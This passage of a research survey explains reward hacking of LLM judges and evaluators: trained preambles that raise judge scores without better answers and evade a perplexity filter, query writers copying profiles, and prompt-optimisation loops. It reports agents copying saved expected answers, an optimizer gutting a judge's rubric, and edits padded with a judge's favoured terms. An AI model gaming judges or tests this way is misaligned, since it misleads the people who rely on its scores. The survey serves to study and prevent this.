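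The preambles scored highest for all three models, but they had an advantage because only their generators had been trained against this judge. The universal phrase came from a search on a different dataset. For Llama 3.1 70B, the preambles beat the phrase by 0.05 points, less than the standard deviation between runs.

The gains over untreated answers are 0.64 points for Command R7B (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00), 0.35 for Command R (0.25 to 0.93) and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B (0.02 to 0.59). All three intervals exclude zero, but the Llama interval does so only narrowly.

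Most of the improvement came from a few subjects. Command R7B's average score rose from 3.43 to 6.51 in mathematics, from 6.33 to 7.49 in coding and from 5.25 to 5.89 in reasoning. Mathematics alone accounted for 60% of that model's gain, and the three subjects together for 95%. Its scores barely moved in writing, extraction and the humanities, where they were already about 8.5 or higher.

Llama 3.1 70B gained in different subjects. Its reasoning score rose from 5.19 to 6.64, while its mathematics and coding scores fell by 0.25 and 0.21. Each subject has only 20 questions, so a few answers can shift these averages considerably.

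The preambles also worked on follow-up questions, although UltraFeedback, the generators' training data, contains none. Command R7B gained 0.67 points on follow-ups and 0.61 on opening questions, so the generators had evidently learned something that applies beyond their training questions.

### Accuracy and human ratings

For mathematics and reasoning questions, the judge received a reference answer along with the model's response. Alazraki and colleagues also checked the final answers automatically. Across the three answering models, 45.9% were correct without preambles and 44.2% with them. The judge gave higher scores to the answers produced with preambles, even though they were correct no more often and the judge had the reference answers.

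That check pools the three models, so it could hide a real improvement in one of them, and it covers only two subjects. The researchers therefore had machine learning experts rate Command R7B's answers in all eight subjects, without telling them which answers came from the pipeline with preambles.

| Measure for Command R7B | Without preambles | With preambles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 7.29 | 7.93 |
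| Human average rating | 6.22 | 6.24 |
| Human label "Good" | 118 | 113 |
| Human label "Fair" | 50 | 54 |
| Human label "Poor" | 72 | 73 |

The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.78, so their ratings were not just noise. The judge scored answers written without preambles 1.07 points higher than the experts did, and answers written with preambles 1.69 points higher. Only the 0.62-point increase, which appeared through training, counts as exploitation.

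The human ratings don't rule out a small improvement. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is only a guess, the 95% interval for the difference, with 240 ratings on each side, would extend roughly half a point either way. Some real improvement would then be possible, but not enough to explain the whole rise in the judge's score.

### Was it the layout?

Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judge rewarded tidier answers. Models given the preambles tended to split their reasoning into separate paragraphs under explanatory headings.

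In one example, Command R7B had to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct answer is 3. Without a preamble, the model wrote a few plain paragraphs and answered 7. With a preamble, it set out four numbered steps with bold headings, which looked more careful, but its answer of 10 was further from the correct one.

Nobody has tested the suggestion on these answers. A direct test would be to reformat the untreated answers without changing their content and have Command R+ score them again. If layout caused the gain, most of it should reappear.

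Evidence from other judges makes the idea plausible. *Judging the Judges* tested five models, not including Command R+, on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. Two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average, so the four judges' preference went well beyond any real gain in readability.

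Other results suggest that layout has less influence when the answers differ in quality. In the tests by Yin and colleagues described earlier, giving the wrong answer a tidier layout rarely misled three newer judges. The two findings are compatible, because a judge may use layout mainly to choose between answers that otherwise look equally good, and a weak judge of mathematics often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

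Length alone explains little of the gain. Making Command R7B's answers longer raised its mathematics score only from 3.43 to 3.88, while the preambles raised it to 6.51. But tidier answers may also spell out more intermediate steps, and the judge may have given partial credit for those.

### Transfer to other models and judges

A generator trained for one answering model usually worked with the others too. Each of the last three columns in the table is for one generator, named after the model it was trained with.

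| Answering model | No preamble | Trained with Command R7B | Trained with Command R | Trained with Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.68 | 7.40 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.01 | 8.18 | 7.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.21 | 8.19 | 8.22 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, generators trained for other models did almost as well as its own. Command R kept about half of its gain or a little less. The smallest gain was 0.11, from using the Llama generator with Command R7B.

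The researchers also had three other judges score Command R7B's answers. None of them had taken part in training.

| Judge | No attack | Best of the five edits | Trained preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 7.71 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.39 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.18 | 9.44 |

These gains, between 0.31 and 0.49 points, are smaller than the 0.64 from the training judge but still substantial. However, the human raters found almost no difference between answers with and without preambles from this same model. The judges seem to share a weakness, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers improved, though a developer would probably believe three held-out judges from two other companies.

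The preambles helped less clearly on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, which uses a scale from 0 to 100. They raised Command R7B's score from 58.3 to 61.8 when Command R+ was the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, which was not used in training, the score rose from 27.6 to 28.8, but this increase is within the variation between runs and may be chance.

### Readable and unreadable preambles

The generators based on Command R7B wrote fluent advice. For a question asking for a short email to a supervisor, one explained how to structure the message, what tone to take and which points to mention, and recommended proofreading.

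The Llama generator wrote much stranger preambles. For the same question, it kept repeating one vague phrase about giving a specific example. When the researchers withheld the question and gave it only a general instruction, it produced long runs of letters with no apparent meaning. These still raised the judge's scores, but random strings of the same length did not. The generator had therefore learned particular strings that changed the answering model's responses in ways the judge favored, though a person can't see why they work.

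Alazraki and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the KL weight. They had tuned it on Command R7B, and with the same low value the Llama generator drifted from normal language much faster. Command R7B stayed fluent with the same weight when it trained with Command R, so the weight can't be the only cause.

The preambles did not need to fit the question, either. When the generators received only a general instruction, the overall scores were still 7.76 for Command R7B, 8.14 for Command R and 8.19 for Llama 3.1 70B, which preserved 73% to 89% of the original gains. With no instruction at all, the scores were 7.70, 8.13 and 8.18. Some preambles in this last condition had nothing to do with answering questions. One explained software version numbers, and another discussed commonly confused verbs, such as "lie" and "lay".

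This makes it unlikely that the generators worked mainly by supplying useful facts or hints about individual questions. The results fit better with a general push towards a certain style of answer, which the layout explanation would also predict.

### Detection from the answer alone

The researchers tried to detect the attack in Command R7B's answers with a *perplexity* filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and strings added to an answer often have high perplexity. The filter checked every stretch of ten tokens and flagged an answer if any stretch's perplexity exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag no more than 5% of answers generated without the attack.

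Sixteen people with relevant expertise then marked answers as attacked or not. They had read descriptions of all six attacks, including the preambles.

| Method | Missed by the filter | Flagged by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | not applicable | 12% |
| Verbosity | 91% | 49% |
| Bandwagon | 93% | 100% |
| Authority | 88% | 96% |
| Refinement | 66% | 95% |
| Universal phrase | 4% | 97% |
| Trained preambles | 90% | 14% |

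The filter also missed several of the cruder attacks, but people easily spotted most of those. Only the preambles got past both the filter and the people. The annotators labelled 400 answers in total, or about 57 per condition if split evenly, so the difference between 14% and 12% would be roughly one answer.

Neither test covered the preambles. Someone reading a submitted answer usually can't see them, but the pipeline's developer can, and would notice at once that the Llama generator was writing nonsense. Reading them would help less with Command R7B's fluent advice, which accompanied the largest gain in score.

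Fluent advice from a prompt writer that raises accuracy can be hard to tell from the advice of one that doesn't. Singhal and colleagues raised accuracy with a prompt writer trained on automatic checks of correctness. One prompt it wrote during training tells the model to trace every step, list the constraints and verify the result before answering. One of the Command R7B preambles tells the model to work step by step, show its work and check the answer before handing it in.

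### How far the result applies

All the models in this experiment are now old. Command R+ dates from April 2024, and the three held-out judges date from 2024 or earlier. Later judges may be harder to exploit in this way, but no one seems to have repeated the experiment with them. Alazraki and colleagues also used only one training judge. They suspected that using several would make the preambles transfer even better to unfamiliar judges, but decided against it because of the cost and delays of querying them.

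The gains also shrank as the answering models got stronger, from 0.64 points for Command R7B to 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B. Strong models may leave less to exploit, but Llama 3.1 70B also started closer to the top of the scale and used settings tuned for a different family of models. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that a strong answering model is a safeguard.

Later work has used similar designs for constructive purposes. Singhal and colleagues trained a prompt writer that raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, compared with a plain prompt, by 16.8 percentage points on a set of puzzles and 12.2 on difficult reasoning problems. The same prompt writer without training raised it by 5.5 and 4.4 points. Training a prompt writer can therefore produce real improvements when a program checks the answers. But the tasks and models differ too much from those of Alazraki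 and colleagues to show that the reward alone explains the different results.

Asawa and colleagues come closer to an ordinary use of a judge. In one task, their advisor had to learn individual students' preferences. Some students preferred worked solutions that included questions for the reader or presented several methods. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each solution matched the student's preferences, and the trained advisor scored 0.948 out of 1. In another task, GPT-5 mini judged whether reviews were at the right reading level, and accepted 99.6% of them.

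The researchers found that training on the mathematics task left the accuracy of the solutions essentially unchanged. This is reassuring because the judge scored only presentation, whereas flat accuracy is a warning sign in the preamble experiment, where the judge was supposed to reward correct answers. Unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the solutions suited the students, however. The students' preferences were simple and explicit, so the judge may well have been right about them nearly every time, but confirming this would require a gold measure of the preferences, such as blind human ratings of whether each solution had the features its student wanted.

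## Search-query writers and prompt rewriters

Developers deliberately trained the preamble generators to inflate a judge's scores. At LinkedIn, Liu and colleagues wanted their model to write useful job-search queries, but one version learned to copy people's profiles instead.

### Job-search queries at LinkedIn

A good query written from a member's profile names the role and perhaps the seniority and field. It leaves out employers, towns, dates and other details specific to that member, because they would narrow the search to jobs that closely match the member's history. Liu and colleagues call this property *portability*.

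The query writer was Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers had already fine-tuned for the task. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored the query itself against a rubric, and the researchers rescaled its scores to between −1 and 1. The KL penalty's weight was only 0.001.

An early rubric did not penalize copying. After GRPO training with it, the model's queries averaged 105.9 characters, compared with 14 to 18 for all other versions of the model. When the researchers regraded these queries with a later rubric, the same judge put 82.7% of them in the lowest tier.

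The judge may have applied the early rubric correctly, in which case the error was in the rubric. Text copied from a member's profile always fits that profile, so a rubric that rewards fit and ignores copying will tend to favour it. Liu and colleagues don't report what the copied queries scored under the early rubric, so the size of the undeserved reward is unknown.

### The copying rule

The researchers rewrote the rubric around five criteria: understanding of the member, role and seniority, locale, portability and conciseness. They also added a rule that if a query shares six consecutive words with the profile, or copies a date range from it, a program gives it the lowest reward, −1, without calling the judge.

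The rule can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose three of the four queries in a GRPO group score 0, and the fourth, a copy, wrongly scores 1. The group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so the copy's advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, and training makes it more likely. With the rule, the copy scores −1 and its advantage becomes −1.5. The rule also takes little compute and rarely penalizes a good query, but a model could evade it by copying five words or changing one.

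Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a held-out judge from another model family, served as a check on the results. The table gives both judges' average scores. All versions except the one marked "early rubric" used the new rubric.

| Version | Training judge | Held-out judge | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.282 | 0.595 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, early rubric | −0.815 | −0.646 | 105.9 |
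| GRPO, no rule | 0.374 | 0.559 | 17.1 |
| GRPO with the rule | 0.548 | 0.706 | 17.2 |
| REINFORCE++, no rule | 0.524 | 0.702 | 16.7 |
| RLOO, no rule | 0.525 | 0.688 | 17.2 |
| PPO, no rule | 0.389 | 0.612 | 18.3 |

The rule raised GRPO's held-out score by 0.147. Liu and colleagues call this the largest shift in their results, but rewriting the rubric raised the score by 1.205, about eight times as much. They also argue that no such rule alone could have made the early rubric work, though they did not test the rule with that rubric.

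### Was the model still exploiting the judge?

Without the rule, GRPO shows the usual sign of exploitation. The training judge's score rose from 0.282 to 0.374, while the held-out judge's score fell from 0.595 to 0.559. However, the fall of 0.036 is small. The held-out judge graded 1,000 queries, so each average has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. That margin covers only the choice of profiles. Training with a different random seed might also give a different result, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

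Copying probably doesn't explain the fall, given other numbers in the table. Six words usually take 30 characters or more, but the queries from GRPO without the rule averaged 17.1 characters. If copies averaged 35 characters and the other queries stayed at the original 14.1, copies would make up about 14% of the output. The true share was probably much lower, since the versions that did well also averaged about 17 characters. Date ranges are shorter and could fit, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often this version copied anything.

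The version with the rule also scored higher with the training judge, at 0.548 compared with 0.374. If copying had been an effective way to raise that judge's scores, banning it should have lowered the score or left it unchanged. Occasional rewards for copying may have disrupted training without copying ever becoming an effective strategy, or the two runs may have differed partly by chance. The early rubric is therefore the clearer case of exploitation, and the comparison with and without the rule is weaker evidence than the 0.147 gain suggests.

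### The 2.4-fold inflation

GRPO with the rule raised the training judge's score by 0.265 over the starting model and the held-out judge's score by 0.111. The first gain is 2.4 times the second, a ratio Liu and colleagues call the inflation factor.

Exploitation is only one possible reason for the gap. The held-out judge's rubric had a sixth criterion, which penalized queries that were too general and refusals to suggest a query when the profile clearly supported one. The training judge also graded about 50,000 queries, while the held-out judge graded only 1,000 of them. The researchers report that Llama behaved similarly with the training rubric, but give no figures.

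The starting model also had more room to improve on the training judge's scale, where it scored 0.718 below the maximum, compared with 0.405 below for the held-out judge. The gains were 37% and 27% of the available room, a ratio of about 1.35. Neither ratio is the correct one, but the difference between them shows that the factor depends heavily on how the judges use their scales.

The factor also doesn't measure copying. REINFORCE++ has a factor of 2.3 and RLOO 2.6 by the same calculation, although the researchers found no copying in either. The researchers could find out how much of each gain was real with a true gold measure, for instance by running the queries and asking people whether the member is qualified for the jobs returned.

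### Why GRPO did worse

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO suffered more than RLOO because it divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO only compares each score with the average of the other scores in the group.

Suppose again that three queries score 0, but the copy gets an undeserved score of only 0.5. RLOO gives the copy an advantage of 0.5, half of what it would give a copy that scores 1. GRPO gives the copy an advantage of 1.5 whether it scores 0.5 or 1. Rare and fairly small judging errors can therefore have a large effect under GRPO.

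But the division also enlarges small deserved differences, so it makes GRPO more sensitive to all rare high scores, not just mistaken ones. PPO doesn't compare scores within a group, yet it gained 0.107 with the training judge and only 0.017 with the held-out judge, a gain within the margin of error. Repeating the GRPO run without the division would be a direct test, but the researchers did not report one. They also did not try the rule with the other three methods.

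### When copying is the right answer

Copying can also earn a reward when there is no judge. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to rewrite search queries, using NDCG@10 as the reward. NDCG@10 measures how many relevant documents appear among the first ten results and how near the top they are. The researchers found that models trained this way tended to return the user's query unchanged, which they describe as reward hacking.

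Leaving the query alone was a sensible choice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663 and the untrained model's rewrites 0.637. The prompt also mattered, as this comparison from SAGE shows:

| Training condition | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows keeping the query | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
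| Same prompt, plus a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Encouraging the model to try new queries improved retrieval, so copying the original query had held it back. The penalty almost eliminated copying but did not improve the results. The copying was a failure to explore, not exploitation of a judge, because the reward came from labelled search results and an unchanged query that finds the right documents deserves its score.

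Whether rewriting helps depends on the documents being searched. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) compares rewriting every query with rewriting none. Rewriting lowered the retrieval score from 0.500 to 0.448 on FiQA, a set of financial questions, but raised it from 0.513 to 0.559 on TREC-COVID, which covers pandemic research. A ban on copying suits LinkedIn, where the input is a whole profile, but can do harm where the input is already a good query.

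### Other query rewriters

TikTok's video search is another case from ordinary product work, though it did not use a prompted judge. In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter query rewriter on scores from the relevance model that ranks videos in the live system. A rewrite earned a high reward if the relevance model scored it as more relevant to videos that users had clicked than to videos they had ignored or to random ones.

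The rewriter learned to write longer and longer queries while the measures based on the reward kept improving. The problem showed up in other measures, including the length of the rewrites and how often they ended before hitting the length limit. Wen and colleagues then reduced the reward for rewrites that were too long, and reduced it again for those that hit the limit. Each penalty was small, but the penalties added up when the model's whole output became wordy. In live tests, the rewriter significantly reduced how often users had to change their query. Few of the other projects have a measure so independent of the reward.

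*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment company Vanguard, combined a judge's score with a retrieval score. The rewriter, like LinkedIn's, was a Qwen3-1.7B model trained with GRPO. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping names and numbers, being specific and being well formed. Before training, they checked that the judge ranked rewrites as the experts did and scored unchanged copies of the question below strong rewrites.

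That check mattered because another part of the reward favours copying. A program lowers the retrieval score if a rewrite drops too many of the question's words or names, so a verbatim copy always avoids this penalty. Bansal and colleagues also set the KL weight to 0.1, a hundred times LinkedIn's.

The rewriter found the answer among the first three results up to 6% more often than rewriters trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The judge's mistakes can't inflate that figure, because a program checks whether the retrieved passages contain the known answer. But the retrieval part of the reward also gave partial credit, so the judge may have contributed little to the gain.

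The online retailer JD trained its rewriter on feedback from its search engine. *Relevance Matters* (2026) describes a reward with three parts: how relevant the rewrite is to the original query, how effective it is, and how much it adds. An unchanged query should score well on relevance but add nothing, so the third part probably discourages the rewriter from copying the query.

### Simulated shoppers

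Two other projects used language models to simulate customers. In *RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems*, Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an invented shopper's profile, the original query and the products the rewritten query returned. This judge predicted how many products the shopper would click, add to the cart and buy. Separate scores measured how relevant the products were and how much they differed from the original results.

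After 1,000 training steps, the Llama-based rewriter had raised the predicted purchase rate from 0.468 to 0.503 and the relevance score from 0.663 to 0.707. The other scores rose too, but they were also part of the reward. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the rewriter returned more distinct relevant products than earlier methods, a measure closely related to the relevance and variety it was trained for. They did not compare the simulated shoppers with real ones.

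During training, the rewriter began adding generic words, such as by changing "red necklace" to "affordable red necklaces for women". The researchers believe such additions preserve the user's intent, but this shopper had mentioned neither a low price nor women. The added words could reflect a useful guess about typical customers or a preference of the simulated ones, and only real customers' behaviour could show which.

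*OptAgent* (Handa, Blincoe and colleagues, 2025), from Etsy, searched for a better version of each query without changing any model's weights. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, set to different degrees of randomness, acted as shoppers. They rated the products each query returned and decided what to buy. An algorithm kept the best queries, combined them and repeated the process.

| Method | Shoppers' average score |
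|---|---|
| Original query | 0.610 |
| One rewrite, no selection | 0.551 |
| Best of eight rewrites | 0.720 |
| OptAgent | 0.744 |

OptAgent's rewritten queries score 22% higher than the original queries, but the same simulated shoppers both selected the winning rewrites and graded them. Some rewrites win because the shoppers happened to overrate them. This raises the rewrites' score but not the original queries' score, so part of the gain is likely to be luck that a fresh evaluation would not repeat.

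On 287 queries, the shoppers' scores had a correlation of 0.552 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.532 between two sets of human ratings. At that correlation, a query one standard deviation above average in the shoppers' scores would be about 0.55 standard deviations above average in human ratings, so much of the improvement could be real. But the correlation describes an ordinary sample of queries, and agreement may be weaker among queries that an algorithm has selected for high scores. For example, Handa and colleagues found that the shoppers relied too heavily on customer reviews and undervalued relevant new products that had none, so a search algorithm could learn to avoid new products.

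### Prompt rewriters for image generators

Image generators respond strongly to words such as "highly detailed" or the names of art styles, so developers train rewriters to expand a user's short request. The judge has to assess both how appealing the resulting image is and how well it matches the request.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, used one model both to rewrite prompts and to judge the resulting images. VILA-v1.5-8B, which reads images as well as text, wrote eight versions of each prompt, and a frozen generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, turned them into images. VILA scored each image for beauty, likely human preference and fit with the original request. Training made VILA more likely to write the prompt behind the best-scoring image and less likely to write the one behind the worst.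 The researchers repeated this process once, and the model also learned to assess its own judgments.

They measured the results with three other models. The aesthetic score predicts how attractive people find an image, PickScore predicts which images people prefer, and the CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text.

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
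| Original | 5.50 | 20.74 | 0.27 |
| Rewriter before self-rewarding | 5.95 | 20.79 | 0.25 |
| After one round | 6.31 | 20.81 | 0.24 |
| After two rounds | 6.59 | 20.86 | 0.24 |

The images' aesthetic scores rose, while their CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its text, fell slightly. Most of that fall came before the self-rewarding rounds, so self-judgment can't explain most of it. The rewriter did develop a strong, consistent style. For "Astronaut rides horse", its prompt described an ultra-detailed fantasy portrait, and "fantasy" and "intricate" were the two most frequent words in its prompts.

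Twenty volunteers preferred images from the final rewriter to images from the rewriter before self-rewarding about 55% of the time. That suggests a modest real improvement in appeal, but the volunteers did not rate how well the images fit the request. The study therefore doesn't test directly for exploitation and offers no clear evidence of it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also don't report how VILA's own scores changed, so readers can't compare that change with the volunteers' preference.

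VILA, the rewriter's judge, made enough mistakes that the rewriter could have exploited them. It agreed with people about which of two images was better in 66.1% of test cases before the self-rewarding rounds and 66.4% after one round, so it hardly improved while the rewriter kept changing.

A rising aesthetic score is also weak evidence of better images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested automatic scorers on 202 pairs of images. In each pair, one image had visible faults, such as duplicated limbs, and the other did not. An aesthetic predictor scored the faultless image higher in only 84 pairs. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers, did so in 133 and gave both images the same score in 7.

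Hong and colleagues also trained an image generator on such scores. Training on a predictor of human preference produced oversaturated colours, and training on an object detector produced simpler scenes. Combining the two helped only partly, and distorted objects appeared under every reward. These results come from training the generator itself. A rewriter in front of a frozen generator could probably get garish colours just as easily by describing them in the prompt, but it can produce distortions only by finding prompts that cause them.

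Some developers train the rewriter and the generator together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with shared rewards in *PromptRL* and report no exploitation by the rewriter. They found a related problem in generators that others had trained without a rewriter. One of these, FlowGRPO, scored 0.92 on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear correctly, but only 0.81 when another model paraphrased the prompts. The same kind of paraphrasing raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3, which had not been trained this way, from 0.58 to 0.63. A generator that has become too dependent on the wording it saw in training can therefore score poorly after rewriting even when the rewriter's prompts are good.

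## Prompts revised automatically to raise a judge's score

Prompt revision changes a standing prompt, the stored instructions that a model reads before every request, whereas the query writers and prompt rewriters described so far produce new text for each request. After the system runs on a set of test cases, a second model, the *optimizer*, reads the failures and edits the prompt. The system then runs again, and the edit stays if the score from a judge or a program rises.

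### GEPA step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a leading example, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It can revise several prompts in one system, such as a search pipeline where one prompt writes queries and another summarizes documents. The developer first splits the examples into a feedback set, which the optimizer learns from, and a validation set for comparing versions. GEPA then repeats these steps:

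1. Pick a version of the system from a pool that at first contains only the original.
2. Choose one of its prompts to revise, taking them in turn.
3. Run the system on three examples from the feedback set. Record the intermediate text, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages or the rubric criteria that an answer failed.
4. Show the optimizer this record and the current prompt, and have it write a new prompt.
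5. Run the new version on the same three examples, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
6. Score a surviving version on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA picks a version in the first step. It looks for versions that do best on at least one validation example, as in this invented case:

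| Version | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

C ties for the best score on example 1, but GEPA ignores it because A does at least as well on every example. Of the remaining two, A leads on two examples and B on one, so GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, although B has the higher average. The simpler rule of always revising the version with the best average tends to get stuck on one approach. In a comparison on four tasks, it raised the average score by 6.1 points, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

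Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of the small open model Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 scored runs per task, and GEPA used about 7,000 at most. GRPO did better on one task, a set of competition mathematics problems. A program can check the results for most of these tasks, so the gains are good evidence that the loop improves systems when the score is reliable.

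A judge's preferences can affect a prompt more directly than they can affect a model's weights. GRPO can reward a pattern only after the model produces it, but GEPA's optimizer uses written feedback as well as scores. If the judge's feedback lists terms missing from an answer, the optimizer can add a request for them to the next prompt, even if the system had almost never used them.

The check on three examples is also easy to pass by luck. If an edit has no effect and each answer independently has a 50% chance of passing, the edited version will still beat the original in 34% of attempts. The larger validation set filters out much of this luck. But if a version gets a single mistaken high score there, and no other version scores as high on that example, it can stay in the pool as a starting point for later edits.

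### What readable text reveals

One of the prompts that GEPA revised was for writing the second search query in a system that answers questions from several documents. The original was one line naming the inputs and the output. The revised prompt explains that the first search has usually covered only one part of the question, and tells the model to look for what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question. It is easy to see why these instructions might help.

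The effect of an instruction can be much harder to guess. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt contained trivia that a reviewer could easily have dismissed as harmless, including the fact that honey never spoils. The prompt cut the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mainly because most responses ended with the placeholder text for the answer instead of an actual answer.

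Generic advice can also make prompts worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several prompt changes on two small open models. When generic rules were added after the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B passed 9 of 30 cases that required it to answer from supplied documents and cite them, down from 26. Clearer instructions about the output format improved both models' data extraction. The experiment shows why an edit that helps on one task needs testing on the others, though it isn't a case of exploitation because no optimizer chose the changes.

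Optimizers can also lower the score they are meant to raise. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started the optimizer GEPA from a defective prompt, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 23.8% to 13.5%.

A system can exploit a score without any stored prompt. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues showed that feedback loops can cause *in-context reward hacking*, where a model learns from the feedback in its context how to exploit a score. The same year, Jane Pan, He He and colleagues showed that this can happen spontaneously when a model repeatedly revises its own work for an evaluator. Neither effect requires changing the model's weights. Wahi points out that a mistake in one such loop may affect only one answer, unlike a bad instruction in a stored prompt.

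### An edit that matched the judge's vocabulary

Wahi's field study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running prompt-revision loops in production. The loops used ten suites of test cases, nine covering contracts and other legal or commercial documents and one covering code quality.

In seven of the suites, an agent read a contract clause, decided whether it broke a policy, quoted the offending words and explained the problem. Human reviewers had already done the same. A program could compare the agent's decisions and quotations with theirs, but a judge had to decide whether the explanations meant the same thing.

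This judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimizer edited the agent's prompt so that every explanation was surrounded by boilerplate containing these terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi reports that nothing in the earlier edits had pointed the optimizer towards the judge's preference for these terms.

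Some of the original explanations may have deserved to pass. In another case from the study, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. They gave different but valid reasons, and the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. If such mistakes were common, 23.1% was too low, and adding boilerplate partly corrected for them. The rise would still count as exploitation, because it came from the judge's sensitivity to wording and not from better work by the agent. But nobody knows how many of the explanations that passed at the end were wrong.

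Precision also measures something slightly different from what the judge scored, since an agent could find the same defects as before but explain them better. Wahi describes the added wording as empty, so better explanations are unlikely here, but blind human ratings of the explanations would have settled the question.

The study does not say how many explanations each percentage is based on, but the seven suites had between 9 and 19 cases each. If each percentage comes from a single run on one suite, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The judge would then have graded a different number of explanations before and after the edit, perhaps because it graded only those for certain clauses. A rise from 3 out of 13 to 12 out of 15 is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could much more easily explain a rise to 4 out of 5.

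The size of the jump could not have shown that the improvement was empty, because real improvements can be large or small. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-document questions with known answers. Singhal and colleagues found that models revising their own prompts gained no more than 3 points on any benchmark, except for one model that started with weak prompts and gained about 9.

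An edit with such a strong effect would also easily get through GEPA's first check. If it raises each explanation's chance of passing from 23.1% to 80%, the new prompt will outscore the old one on three examples about 88% of the time.

### Failures that were not judge errors

Three other incidents in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also produced misleading scores, but the judge's opinions did not cause them.

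In one case, the loop revised the judge's own prompt. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the goal was to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned free-form prose, and the program that read its output recorded a 3 by default when it could not find a rating. The judge had previously given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings. This faulty default lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the prompt without a rubric as the winner.

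Wrong labels caused another failure. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular piece of text and marked the clause as acceptable when that text was missing. It labelled one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Even a perfect judge would have given the same verdict if it had relied on the label.

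In the third incident, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. After Wahi deleted the saved results and removed the file tools, the score fell to 68.1% (32 of 47 cases). On each of six suites, agents that copied scored 100%, while scores without access to the answers ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

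Removing the tools may also have lowered some of the clean scores. Some agents kept trying to open files they could no longer reach, and four cases timed out before Wahi changed the instructions. Copying may therefore not explain the whole gap. The judge was still right that the copied answers matched the expected ones.

These problems need different repairs. A better judge might not have rewarded the boilerplate, but it would not have fixed the default value, the labels or the access to saved answers.

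### Wahi's safeguards

Wahi responded by dividing the work among several models and a controlling agent. A *critic* reads the failures and diagnoses them, and an *optimizer* drafts an edit. Neither can open files, run tests or change the prompt. Every edit then has to pass these checks:

1. A program rejects an edit if it adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. The limit on instructions rises to five when the critic has called for a restructuring.
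2. A *teacher*, which is itself an LLM judge, reviews the text of the edit. It checks, for instance, whether a new rule would apply beyond the cases that prompted it.
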